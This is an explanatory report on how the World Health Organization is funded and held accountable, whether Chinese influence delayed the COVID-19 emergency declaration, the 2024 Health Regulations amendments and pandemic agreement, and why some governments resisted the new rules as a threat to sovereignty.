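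Governments also rely on auditors. *Exploring anti-corruption, transparency, and accountability in the World Health Organization*, a comparison of four international bodies, describes an internal office that audits the WHO's spending, inspects its work and investigates misconduct. The office reports to the Assembly each year, summarizing its investigations, and an external auditor separately checks financial risks and controls. An Independent Expert Oversight Advisory Committee reports to the Board's committee on budget and administration. These bodies can find out whether staff broke the rules or wasted money, but it is up to the Assembly to decide whether the WHO should have spent more on diabetes and less on polio.

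*The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization and the political economy*, a review of proposals for funding the WHO, reports that many analysts still regard weak transparency as one of the organisation's main faults, and that some donors earmark their grants because they suspect mismanagement. A donor that does this gets a report on its own project, but the other member states learn little more about the rest of the organisation.

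### Donors and the public

A donor's threat to withdraw is more credible than the Assembly's sanctions because one donor can carry it out alone. It also puts pressure on a particular manager, whose staff may lose their jobs when the grant ends. Rich governments have influence both as Assembly members and as donors. If the Assembly votes against something they want, they can often pay for a related project within the approved programme, which a poor government cannot do.

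A citizen who objects to the WHO's advice has to persuade their government, whose health ministry sends a delegation to Geneva. Morris and colleagues at the International Center for Law & Economics complain that health officials rather than elected politicians dominate the WHO's governing bodies. In a democracy, those officials answer to a minister and the minister answers to a parliament, but few voters choose a government for its conduct at the World Health Assembly. Citizens of states without free elections lack even this indirect influence.

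The Executive Board may grant "official relations" to international charities, foundations and business associations that have worked with the WHO for some time. These organisations can attend meetings and ask to speak, and the Board reviews their status every three years. This gives campaigners a way to be heard, but it is a poor substitute for public accountability because trade associations can get the same status and the Board can revoke it.

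### The rules for foundations and firms

The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) sets the WHO's rules for dealing with charities, companies, foundations and universities. The rules apply to meetings, money, evidence, advocacy and technical work. Member states negotiated the framework for four years, and the WHO still applied it in 2026.

When a WHO department wants to work with one of these bodies, it first checks whether the proposal fits the WHO's programme. The body must disclose its owners or members, its leadership and its sources of income. A specialised unit then checks who the body is ("due diligence") and what could go wrong with the proposal ("risk assessment"). The unit makes a recommendation, and the department usually makes the final decision. A separate group in the Secretariat reviews cases that staff refer to it. The WHO should go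 ahead only if the benefit to public health outweighs the remaining risk. It publishes a summary in an online register, and member states can ask to see the full assessment.

The WHO refuses all dealings with the tobacco and arms industries. Its rules for other donors vary by type and are much stricter for companies than for foundations.

| Issue | Companies | Foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for standards, norms and policies | Not allowed | Allowed |
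| Paying for work in whose outcome the donor has a direct commercial interest | Not allowed, except for some clinical trials and product development | No specific rule, but a general bar on conflicts of interest |
| Dependence on the donor | A programme must not come to depend on company money | Programmes "should strive" not to depend on a single source |
| Lending staff to the WHO | Not allowed | Allowed, with limits |

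The Gates Foundation supplied more than half of the WHO's polio eradication money in 2022–23. The framework would prohibit a company from holding that position, but for a foundation, avoiding such dependence is only an aspiration. The framework also requires that a gift not give the donor a chance to influence how the WHO manages its operations. A foundation can comply with this and still choose which operations exist, because it decides what to pay for.

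The WHO has reason to treat drug companies and foundations differently, because a drug company can profit from a WHO guideline and a foundation usually cannot. Its framework for non-state actors requires foundations to be independent of companies and lets the WHO reclassify any body that a company controls. The framework does not cover governments, so none of these checks applied to the largest voluntary contribution in 2024, which came from the United States and was entirely earmarked.

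Campaigners wanted stricter rules on companies. G2H2, a network of civil-society groups in Geneva, objects that the framework clearly excludes only the tobacco and arms industries. The framework does define a conflict of interest in general terms, as an outside interest that could unduly influence the WHO's work, but it asks only for "particular caution" with makers of alcohol or sugary drinks, for example. *Big food and the World Health Organization*, a study of lobbying by makers of ultra-processed food, reports that the framework has been described as an open door rather than a fence, and notes that business welcomed the rules.

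Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, found another weakness in the final negotiations. Staff can use a simpler check for "low risk" proposals, but the negotiators left the Secretariat to set the criteria later in a staff guide. They also deleted a proposal to pool company money in a fund, which could have weakened the link between a company and the project it paid for.

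If an outside body breaks the rules, the WHO can send a warning, end the relationship or return the money. The Board receives a report on the framework every year, and the Assembly ordered an evaluation for 2019, with results due in January 2020 (Intellectual Property Watch, 2016). In a health emergency the Director-General may relax the procedures, provided that member states hear about it promptly.

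### Anonymous money and the WHO Foundation

In 2020 a separate charity, the WHO Foundation, began raising money for the WHO from sources the WHO itself cannot easily approach, including companies and rich individuals. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said it would help provide money without earmarks. The charity's founding chair promised to give "as flexibly and predictably as possible".

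Maani, Adrion and Collin (2025), in *Who funds the WHO Foundation*, examined every donation the Foundation disclosed up to the end of 2023. The donations totaled $82.8 million, of which 62% was anonymous. They graded the disclosures from A to E on a scale that the news site openDemocracy had designed for British think tanks.

| Period | Donations disclosed | Anonymous share | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
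| May 2020 to December 2021 | $28.2 million | 33.9% | B |
| 2022 | $38.4 million | 72.7% | D |
| 2023 | $16.1 million | 87.1% | D |

The grades depend only on donors who gave $100,000 or more. For a B, an organisation must name the donors of at least 85% of this money. Anonymous gifts of that size rose from 9.6% of all donations in the first period to 79.8% in 2023. (The study's text gives 16.8% for the first period, which would make the B doubtful, but its table supports the lower figure.) The share rose in 2023 mainly because named donors left. Anonymous donations halved that year, from $27.9 million to $14.0 million, but named ones fell from $10.5 million to $2.1 million.

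Donors gave just under $40 million, nearly half of the total, for the Foundation's running costs. A single anonymous donor gave more than $11 million for this purpose in 2023, over two thirds of that year's donations. Much of the rest went to particular appeals, such as those for COVID-19 and Ukraine, so the Foundation has supplied little of the flexible funding its founders promised.

The WHO itself names every contributor, but the Foundation's chief executive has defended donor anonymity by saying that other fundraisers pursue donors once their wealth is known. Anonymity is easier to justify for a private person giving to a local charity than for donors to a body that uses the WHO's logo and advertises its "unparalleled access to WHO" to corporate partners. The Foundation's gift policy excludes only tobacco and firearms manufacturers, and outsiders cannot tell whether an anonymous donor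 sells alcohol or oil.

Maani and colleagues worked from lists that the Foundation published voluntarily, not from audited accounts, and found no case of an anonymous donor changing a WHO decision. All the donations over more than three and a half years equal only about ten days of the WHO's 2024 revenue. The Foundation may matter more in future, because in October 2024 it pledged $50 million to the WHO from partners including Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and TikTok.

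### Two kinds of critic

Maani and colleagues compare the Foundation's transparency in 2023 with that of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. The institute has published work by Christopher Snowdon, one of the free-market critics who accuse the WHO of serving private donors. People with very different politics make similar complaints about the WHO's funding.

Morris and colleagues argue that the Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies, which pays for much of the world's anti-smoking work, can shape public policy without facing elections, freedom-of-information requests or courts. The same foundations often fund the research that supports a policy, the groups that campaign for it and the WHO programme that recommends it. Each grant may be harmless, but a government seeking independent advice may find that most of its advisers have the same funder. Morris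 and colleagues propose making dues the WHO's main source of income again and holding large foundations to conflict-of-interest rules as strict as those for tobacco companies. They say that governments unwilling to pay higher dues place little value on the WHO's work.

Civil-society groups object to donor control on behalf of the poorer member states. When the Assembly was preparing to approve a fundraising round for late 2024, a leaked draft allowed donors to keep earmarking their donations. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Budget Replenishment Text Keeps Door Open to ‘Earmarked’ Donations*, four groups condemned the draft, although it also called for clearer reporting on earmarked money. Lauren Paremoer of the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, warned that the draft would entrench donors' priorities and damage the WHO's independence. K. M. Gopakumar of Third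 World Network opposed a proposed forum for "investors", where foundations and companies could in effect set priorities while most member states looked on.

The two camps disagree about what the WHO should do with its independence. Morris and colleagues admire its early campaigns against single diseases, above all smallpox, and think it went wrong when it took on the social causes of ill health. They want it to coordinate, share information and provide technical help, and to leave policy on tobacco, alcohol and food to national democracies. Many groups in the other camp want the WHO to confront the companies that sell those products, and they want it free of donor influence partly so that it can.

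Strict rules on conflicts of interest can keep useful products off the WHO's emergency-use list. In 2022 the WHO refused to list a Canadian COVID-19 vaccine because the tobacco company Philip Morris International owned about a third of its maker, although Canada's regulator had already approved the vaccine. Public-health campaigners can answer that companies have long obstructed health rules, and that national governments, which Morris and colleagues would rather trust, face the same lobbyists.

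Higher dues might also disappoint the free-market critics. In 2006–07 the WHO spent a far larger share of its dues than of its voluntary contributions on non-communicable diseases. If that pattern still holds, a WHO funded by dues would probably do more about smoking and diet. Dues return control to the Assembly, where a majority may well want a more active WHO than Morris and colleagues do.

M’ikanatha and Welliver propose a compromise that would not change the WHO's remit. No donor other than a member state could supply more than 3% of the WHO's total financing, or more than 1% if it earmarked the money. The Gates Foundation gave $321 million in 2024, about 10% of the WHO's revenue. Under the 3% cap it could have given about $95 million, and member states would have had to provide the remaining $226 million or cut the work.

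### Did Chinese money delay the COVID-19 alarm?

Critics have often accused the WHO of being slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared losing China's money. Morris and colleagues argue more broadly that an organisation dependent on the goodwill of powerful states and donors will hesitate to challenge them. Their argument has some support, but the evidence for the accusation about China's money is weak.

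The declaration was of a "public health emergency of international concern", the highest formal alert the Director-General can issue under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on the spread of disease. Before declaring one, the Director-General consults a committee of experts and hears from the affected state. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split evenly. It met again on 30 January and recommended declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so the same day. By then there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

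The dispute is therefore about roughly a week, which Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* calls critical. The main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, *COVID-19* (2021), concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. An event has to meet two of four criteria: it has serious effects on health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

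China had little financial leverage at the time. Carnegie Endowment (2020) puts its contributions at $86 million in 2019, less than a tenth of the American total and roughly 3% of the WHO's income. Most of this was dues, which China owed regardless of what the WHO said about it. Its voluntary contribution, which it could freely withdraw, was $10.4 million in 2017. The WHO did not depend on China's existing contributions, though it may have hoped for larger gifts later.

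The WHO depended on China for information about the outbreak. A Chinese laboratory had decoded almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. Fortune (2020) reported that the delay held back tests and the recognition of cases abroad, and that the lack of detailed patient data made it harder to tell how fast the virus was spreading. Michael Ryan, the head of the WHO's emergencies programme, complained privately, "This would not happen in Congo." The WHO had no standing permission to send a mission, and its first did not reach Wuhan until 20 January, nearly three weeks after it had learned of the outbreak.

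This shortage directly affected the decision. According to the Independent Panel's staff, the experts who split on 23 January had limited information and could only choose between the full alarm and none. *Popper's Critical Rationalism as a Response to the Problem of Induction*, a study of how officials reasoned about the early outbreak, also suggests that WHO experts hesitated because they wanted more local data. Tedros travelled to China between the two committee meetings. The WHO says he went to gather information and seek cooperation. A WHO leader who needed data from an unwilling government would have had good reason to make that trip, though a critic might see it as deference.

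Diplomatic habit probably mattered too. Gulf News reported that officials worried about singling out one country and about the effect on people in China, and that UN agencies generally avoid criticising states. The WHO has sometimes been just as discreet with countries that give it far less. According to the Independent Panel's staff, the WHO worked behind the scenes rather than reacting publicly when cholera broke out in Ethiopia. Its need for access is a much more likely explanation for this than fear of losing donations.

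None of this fully excuses the Director-General, who had the legal authority to declare an emergency on 23 January without the committee's agreement. An earlier Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, spoke out during the SARS outbreak of 2003, so a Director-General can do so despite the pressures of the office. Experts interviewed for the Independent Panel disagreed about whether Tedros should have acted alone. The Panel placed much of the blame on the Regulations, which it found "constrain rather than facilitate" rapid action, and on governments. Most governments did little even after the WHO declared an emergency, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month", so an earlier declaration might have changed less than critics suppose.

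The Panel's staff reported concerns that financial dependence makes the WHO cautious about judging its members, and the Panel wanted more reliable funding. But higher dues would not have brought a team to Wuhan any sooner. To speed up access, the Panel recommended letting the WHO investigate a possible pandemic without waiting for the affected state's approval. Only governments could grant this power, and Morris and colleagues oppose giving it to an organisation they think already has too much authority.

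## What do the 2024 Health Regulations amendments and the pandemic agreement require?

After COVID-19, governments negotiated two sets of rules, and neither lets the WHO investigate an outbreak without the affected state's consent. The World Health Assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024 and the pandemic agreement, a new treaty, on 20 May 2025. Both include duties to prepare for outbreaks and to cooperate, but governments still decide on lockdowns, vaccination and borders. The amendments have applied to most member states since September 2025. The pandemic agreement is not yet binding because governments are still negotiating an annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines.

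### Opting out and opting in

The WHO's constitution gives the Assembly two ways to make binding rules. Ramakrishnan of Third World Network explains that the Health Regulations rest on Article 21, which lets the Assembly adopt regulations on a few subjects, including the international spread of disease. Regulations bind every member state that does not reject them in time, so a government that does nothing is bound. Article 19 lets the Assembly adopt treaties, which bind only the states that later ratify them.

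The Director-General notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, according to a British government statement to the UK Parliament. The United Kingdom had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject them or enter reservations, which are exceptions to particular provisions. The amendments took effect in most member states on 19 September 2025, according to South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries. A state that rejected them remains under the older version. Amendments used to take effect 24 months after notification, but in 2022 the Assembly cut this to 12 months and also shortened the time for rejecting them.

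The treaty route is slower. In committee, 124 states voted for the pandemic agreement, none against, and 11 abstained, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*. Some others were absent or had lost their vote because they owed dues. The full Assembly adopted the text by consensus the next day, but joining the consensus does not commit a state to ratify. According to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), a release from the WHO's regional office for the Americas, the Assembly must adopt the annex before governments can sign. The agreement then takes effect only if 60 of them ratify it, which in many countries requires parliament's approval.

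| | 2024 amendments | Pandemic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 1 June 2024 | 20 May 2025 |
| How a state becomes bound | By not rejecting them in time | By ratifying |
| Takes effect | 19 September 2025 for most states | 30 days after the 60th ratification |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not open for signature, so no ratifications |
| Penalty for a breach | None in the text | None in the text |

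A state that ratifies the agreement can give notice to leave after two years, and its departure takes effect a year later. Once the agreement is in force, its parties may also decide that a new annex on technical or administrative matters will bind every party that does not object within six months.

### What the amendments changed

The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amendments and marks each addition and deletion. The most visible addition is a new alert, the "pandemic emergency". It is a more serious form of the public health emergency of international concern, the alert that the WHO declared for COVID-19 in January 2020. The event must be a communicable disease that meets all of four conditions:

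- It is spreading widely to and within several countries.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
- It needs rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

For the first three, a high risk is enough, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before a pandemic has fully developed.

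Under the Regulations alone, the new alert has almost no legal effect. An ordinary emergency already triggers the Director-General's recommendations, the WHO's work on access to medicines and the states' duty to help one another. The new alert will matter more if the pandemic agreement takes effect, because declaring one would then oblige some manufacturers to supply the WHO with vaccines. The alert also would not have helped the experts who disagreed in January 2020 about whether COVID-19 was an emergency, because they lacked a level below an emergency and the amendments added one above it.

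Each state already had a "focal point", an office that exchanges information with the WHO. Each state must now also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate implementation of the Regulations within the country, although one body may do both jobs. Governments presumably wanted a coordinator because a focal point in a health ministry may have little influence over border police or the agriculture ministry. States must change their laws or administrative arrangements where needed.

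The main binding duties concern detection and reporting. A government must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours and notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if an event may be an international emergency. It must also build "core capacities", such as surveillance, laboratories and access to health services, within five years of the Regulations' entry into force for that state. It can obtain a two-year extension and, in exceptional cases, up to two more years. The amendments added communicating about risks and addressing misinformation to these capacities.

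The Regulations define the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice", and the amendments did not change that definition. Temporary recommendations, which the Director-General issues during an emergency, expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. States must take practicable steps to make airlines and shipping companies follow health measures that the WHO has recommended, but only those that the state itself has adopted.

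The amendments also deal with access to vaccines, tests, medicines and protective equipment. Ramakrishnan found that the 2005 Regulations lacked explicit duties on this subject. During an emergency, the WHO must now assess what countries need, publish the results and work to remove barriers to supply. It must also share a product's technical file within 30 days of a regulator's request if the manufacturer has consented. When another state or the WHO asks for help, governments must cooperate "subject to applicable law and available resources", for instance by encouraging companies to supply poorer countries, but they don't have to give up any doses. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a South Centre research paper, welcomes the new attention to equity but discusses the limits of the WHO's authority to act on it.

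The amendments create a committee of all states party to the Regulations to oversee how the rules work in practice. It must meet at least every two years, and a smaller subcommittee will give it technical advice. The text describes the committee as "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and rules out punishment. A government that hides an outbreak would break international law, but the committee could do little more than discuss how to help it comply.

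The South Centre says the amendments give the WHO no new powers, and this is right about power over governments. The amendments let the Director-General apply a new label to an outbreak and give the Secretariat more work on medical supplies, but they do not let the WHO compel states to do anything new.

### What the pandemic agreement adds

The Regulations are mainly about detecting and responding to outbreaks. The WHO's *Pandemic Agreement* (2025) covers more of what happens before and after, including the spread of diseases from animals to humans and the manufacture of vaccines. Each party would have to maintain plans for prevention and surveillance, strengthen its health system and workforce, and make sure its medicines regulator can review products quickly. It would also report on its progress, and the Secretariat would publish the reports.

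Governments need only carry out many of these duties "subject to the availability of resources", "as appropriate" or in line with national law. Some of the articles that matter most to poorer countries are among the weakest. During a pandemic a rich government must "consider" setting aside part of its vaccine purchases for countries in difficulty, and it "should avoid" stockpiling much more than it needs. It must promote the transfer of technology to manufacturers elsewhere, but only on terms that both sides have agreed.

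The article on publicly funded research is firmer. Each party must have a policy on putting conditions into its research grants and contracts so that the resulting products reach poorer countries in an emergency. Each government chooses the conditions, which might include affordable prices or licences for other manufacturers.

Article 22 of the pandemic agreement addresses the fear that the WHO would run countries' pandemic policies. It states that nothing in the agreement gives the Secretariat or the Director-General authority to direct national law or policy, or to require measures such as travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. The clause is unusually specific for a treaty, and it leaves little room to argue that the Secretariat has acquired such powers by implication.

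A Conference of the Parties, in which each state has one vote, would supervise the agreement. Article 22 does not mention the Conference, but other articles limit its powers. Its guidelines on prevention would not be binding, and amendments it adopted would apply only to the parties that accepted them. Its mechanism for checking implementation would be "non-punitive", like the committee under the Regulations. Two governments in a dispute could go to arbitration only if both agreed in writing.

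### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

The most ambitious part of the agreement, Article 12, establishes a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System (PABS), which is unfinished. Countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with the WHO to provide vaccines, tests and treatments.

In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its production as it is made. It would donate at least 10% of its production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses a month would aim to provide 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. The WHO would distribute the supplies according to risk and need. The system would also include yearly payments and might include licences for manufacturers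 in developing countries.

The exchange is meant to give each side something it lacks. The country where an outbreak begins has the first samples but may have no vaccine industry, and it may reasonably doubt that it will be among the first to get vaccines. A company needs the pathogen or its sequence to start work, but if it can download the sequence from an open database, it may not need a sample and so has less reason to sign a contract. The annex therefore has to settle whether companies can see the sequences before they accept any obligations.

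African governments want manufacturers to accept obligations before they can use samples and data. Under their "federated model", countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and a manufacturer would first have to sign an access agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). Algeria, speaking for the African group, objected to "access by design and benefit by convenience". Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean, responded to the point that companies can find sequences anyway by arguing that countries will share faster if they can trace how others use their data and see what they receive in return.

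A system that makes each user sign contracts first could slow down researchers who only want to develop a test. In January 2020, researchers needed the sequence of the new coronavirus within days. Article 12 calls for both traceability and open access to data but doesn't settle how to reconcile them. It specifies that all parts of the system must start at the same time, so countries would not have to share pathogens under it while the benefits were still under discussion.

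The Assembly had asked for the annex by May 2026, but in July WHO (2026) reported that member states had agreed they needed more time. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the eighth round of talks in September called for contracts. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that the round covered questions as basic as which pathogens the system should include. Governments were also still discussing which laboratories and sequence databases would take part and who an advisory group would report to.

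The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a deal. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits, and that negotiators planned further rounds for January, February and March. The new target is the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if governments meet that target, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications.

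### Who is supposed to pay

Neither the amendments nor the agreement sets new compulsory dues. Governments are to pay for most of the work in their own countries, and both texts require them to maintain or increase domestic funding "as necessary", within their laws and available resources. Governments must also work together to find money for poorer countries, but no government owes a particular sum.

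The amendments create a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to identify funding gaps, list available sources of money, help countries apply to them and attract voluntary contributions. They do not describe it as a fund. The pandemic agreement would use the same mechanism, which would then answer to the World Health Assembly for its work on the Regulations and to the Conference of the Parties for its work on the agreement. The two bodies could have different members.

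The new committee under the Regulations must adopt the detailed rules by consensus. The committee's first session was due to begin on 31 August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. On that day, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) argued that the draft rules could weaken governments' oversight of how the Regulations work.

The Conference of the Parties would also adopt its budget by consensus. The large payers could not then be outvoted, as they can be in the Assembly, but any single party could hold up the budget.

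The yearly payments under the pathogen system could become a more dependable source of income if the annex makes them part of manufacturers' contracts. The arrangements otherwise rely heavily on voluntary contributions, which already dominate the WHO's finances. The agreement encourages governments to share vaccines and other products "unearmarked", but its finance article contains no similar request about money. The amendments also give the Secretariat new duties, such as assessing the need for medical products, but no new source of income to pay for this work.

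### One outbreak, step by step

Suppose in January 2027 doctors in country A find a cluster of severe pneumonia cases that no known virus explains. Countries A, B and C have all accepted the amendments, and the pandemic agreement is not yet in force.

A's government must assess the reports and notify the WHO. If it stays silent, the WHO can follow up reports from other sources and ask A to verify them, but it cannot fine A or suspend its membership of the Regulations. The WHO then offers to help assess the outbreak, perhaps by sending a team, which A can refuse. If A refuses and the risk is serious enough, the WHO "should" tell other states what it knows under the amended text, which replaced "may" in the old one. The WHO must still take A's views into account.

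The Director-General now believes that the outbreak is an international emergency and consults A. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General seeks advice from an emergency committee of experts, where A can present its case but cannot ask for a postponement. The Director-General then decides whether to declare an emergency. A cannot veto that declaration, or a later declaration of a pandemic emergency if the virus meets the four conditions for one. But A can make the decision harder by withholding data, as China did in 2020.

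With the declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example that A should test departing travellers and that other countries should keep their borders open. A may decline to test them. B adopts the advice, so it must take steps to make its airlines follow it. C closes its border to travellers from A. The Regulations require such measures to have a scientific basis and to restrict travel no more than a reasonable alternative would, so C may be in breach. A can request consultations with C, and the WHO can help arrange them but cannot reopen the border. Each government also decides for itself whether to close schools or require vaccination.

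A company in country B then develops a vaccine. The WHO publishes an assessment of who needs it most and offers a system for distributing it. Country B must cooperate within its laws and resources, but it may buy the first doses for its own population. Country A has no explicit duty under the Regulations to hand over samples of the virus, and might hold them back to bargain for vaccines. The Assembly's 2025 resolution urges governments to follow the pandemic agreement voluntarily if a pandemic emergency comes before the agreement takes effect.

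If the agreement and its annex were in force and the company had signed a contract, the WHO could claim a share of the vaccine. But its claim would be against the company, and B's government could still try to stop the doses at the border. The agreement requires the annex to make exports easier and recognises that emergency trade restrictions should be targeted and temporary, but it does not forbid them.

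## Why were the new health rules resisted as a threat to sovereignty?

The United States rejected the amended International Health Regulations in July 2025. Its Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) claimed, in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), that the amendments would let the WHO order global lockdowns. They do not, but the fear stemmed from a 2022 proposal by one government that states should promise to follow the WHO's recommendations in an emergency. Negotiators had removed that proposal by April 2024, but some opponents kept describing the rules as if they still included it. Opponents also had better arguments. They objected that the rules can bind a country without a vote in its parliament, that negotiators were still changing the wording in the final weeks, and that the texts leave some duties vague.

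### What governments proposed in 2022

The United States helped start the revision of the International Health Regulations but later rejected the result. It and forty other member states were the first to propose revising them, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024). Patnaik and Jager report in *“Equity” Stands A Chance In the International Health Regulations* that governments went on to submit more than 300 proposals.

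The most far-reaching proposal in the WHO's *Article-by-Article Compilation of Proposed Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* was a new Article 13A, under which states would "undertake to follow WHO's recommendations" when responding to an international emergency. The government that proposed it also wanted to delete the word "non-binding" from the definitions of those recommendations. This would have been a large change because Article 18 of the Regulations lets the WHO recommend quarantine, compulsory vaccination and the refusal of entry to travellers.

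Another proposal dealt with states that go further than the WHO advises, for instance by closing a border. If the WHO found such a measure excessive, the state would have had two weeks to change or drop it. The state could have asked the WHO to reconsider, but the decision of the WHO's Emergency Committee would have been final.

An expert Review Committee examined all the proposals, and WHO's *Reference document* (2023) prints its advice beside each one. The committee advised against making recommendations binding and thought they might work better as voluntary advice. It also feared that the procedure for border closures would "unduly impinge on the sovereignty of States Parties". The WHO's own reviewers had therefore raised the sovereignty campaigners' central objection by early 2023.

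| Proposal in 2022 | Review Committee's advice | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| States undertake to follow WHO recommendations in an emergency | Keep recommendations voluntary | Recommendations remain "non-binding advice" |
| A state must drop a measure that the Emergency Committee finds excessive | May impinge on sovereignty | States can consult one another, with the WHO's help |
| Governments make manufacturers supply products as the WHO directs | May exceed the WHO's constitutional mandate | Governments cooperate within their laws and resources |
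| A state makes "reasonable efforts" to let WHO teams reach relevant sites, or explains its refusal | Feasible, according to most members, but "should" would be better than "shall" | No duty to admit a team |
| States recognise digital health documents that meet agreed conditions | Hard to reconcile with differing privacy laws | Documents may be digital or on paper |
| Equity, inclusivity and coherence replace human rights and freedoms as guiding principles | Keep the human rights wording | Human rights wording kept, equity and solidarity added |

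Most of Article 13A was about medical supplies. The WHO would have drawn up a plan for distributing vaccines and other products, and governments would have had to make sure manufacturers in their territory supplied what it asked for. A companion proposal would have obliged states to make exceptions to patents and similar rights. The Review Committee suspected that the experience of COVAX, the voluntary scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, had prompted both proposals. In this context, the sentence about following recommendations was largely an attempt to make countries with drug industries share their products, although on its own it looks like a plan to govern how people live during a pandemic.

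In April 2024 the Bureau, the small group of officials who led the talks, published a full text of its own, which dropped Article 13A and described WHO recommendations as non-binding. Patnaik and Jager call the decision to publish a step towards transparency, meant to counter disinformation. People who warned in 2023 that states might have to obey the WHO were therefore describing a real proposal, though the reviewers had opposed it. That warning was false after the Assembly adopted the final text in June 2024.

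### Who opposed the rules

American hostility to the WHO predates the amendments. President Trump first moved to withdraw the United States in July 2020, two years before the rules were proposed, and President Biden reversed the decision in 2021. The proposed rules therefore did not cause the dispute, though they gave opponents a specific text to attack.

The Biden administration supported the 2024 amendments. *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.*, an analysis by the American health-policy organisation KFF, reports that Republican lawmakers wanted comprehensive reform of the WHO before the United States supported any amendments. Conservative campaigners and media also followed the negotiations, including C-Fam, a group that lobbies at the United Nations on family and abortion policy, and the Washington Stand, a Christian news site. Many of Trump's supporters called the pandemic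 agreement a "power grab" by the WHO, as Cullinan (2025) reports in *Country After Country Endorse Pandemic Agreement in Enormous Show of Support*.

Slovakia was the most visible opponent in Europe. Reuters' *World Health Organization Members Vote in Favour of Global Pandemic Agreement* (2025) describes its prime minister, Robert Fico, as a COVID-19 vaccine sceptic who demanded that his country challenge the agreement. Slovakia forced a vote at the 2025 Assembly on the text, which most delegates had expected to adopt by consensus. But Hungary's nationalist government, then a close ally of Trump, welcomed the agreement and told the Assembly that it did not infringe states' sovereignty.

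### The critics' best case

Critics of the rules argue that during COVID-19, officials used expert advice to restrict ordinary freedoms and then treated people who questioned the advice as a danger to public health. The Hill's *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations* quotes a video in which the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the amendments "open the door" to the propaganda and censorship of those years. Critics also argue that the WHO was too trusting of China, and that with such a record it should have to earn back confidence before it gets a larger role. Voters who dislike the organisation's advice also cannot remove its Director-General as they could a health minister.

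The critics' legal argument concerns how amendments to the Regulations take effect, and it does not depend on lockdowns. Because silence counts as acceptance, a minister can commit a country to new duties by letting a deadline pass, and the legislature may never vote on them. Supporters answer that the duties are mild, but critics can reply that the next set may not be. The 2022 proposals show what some member states would accept, and Ashley Bloomfield, a co-chair of the talks, told delegates that states would go on reviewing and updating the Regulations. The resolution adopting the amendments calls for a review at the 2027 Assembly of how they are working.

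This is a serious argument about how international bodies acquire authority, and it does not depend on a secret plan or bad intentions at the WHO. Opponents weakened it by claiming that the WHO already had the powers they feared it might gain later.

### Claims that the texts contradict

HHS claimed in a press release that the WHO could order lockdowns, travel restrictions "or any other measures it sees fit". The Director-General can still only recommend such measures. HHS also objected to WHO action on "potential public health risks". A 2022 proposal would have widened the Regulations to cover "all risks with a potential to impact public health", but the adopted text keeps the narrower scope of the 2005 version.

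The claim that the WHO could make people take vaccines is wrong for the same reason. A country may require travellers to show proof of vaccination, and the Regulations have long included a standard certificate for this, but each government decides whether to vaccinate its population. Article 22 of the pandemic agreement also rules out WHO mandates.

In a joint statement published by HHS on 18 July 2025, Kennedy and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, rejected the amendments, saying that they "compel countries to adopt digital health documents". The amended article, however, lets states issue health documents on paper or digitally. The 2022 proposal on recognising digital certificates was closer to what they described, but it would not have required every country to issue them either.

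The rules also do not override national constitutions. The Regulations affirm each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws, and a state's constitution determines what effect an international rule has in its courts. If a duty that a government had accepted conflicted with its constitution, the government would have a problem under international law, but the WHO could not strike down the constitution or enforce the duty.

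Four of the objections raised by opponents who read the texts do not rest on a false claim. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025) is therefore unfair to these opponents when it traces the whole sovereignty issue to "false online claims".

### Four objections with more substance

The first objection, that the rules can bind a state without a vote in its parliament, is true of the Regulations but not of the pandemic agreement, which binds only states that ratify it. Defenders can answer that states accepted this procedure when they joined the WHO, that a parliament can pass a law requiring its government to consult it, and that states can opt out. The Assembly's resolution expressly recognised the right to opt out, and several governments used it. Still, the procedure favours acceptance, because a busy or indifferent government accepts the rules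 by doing nothing.

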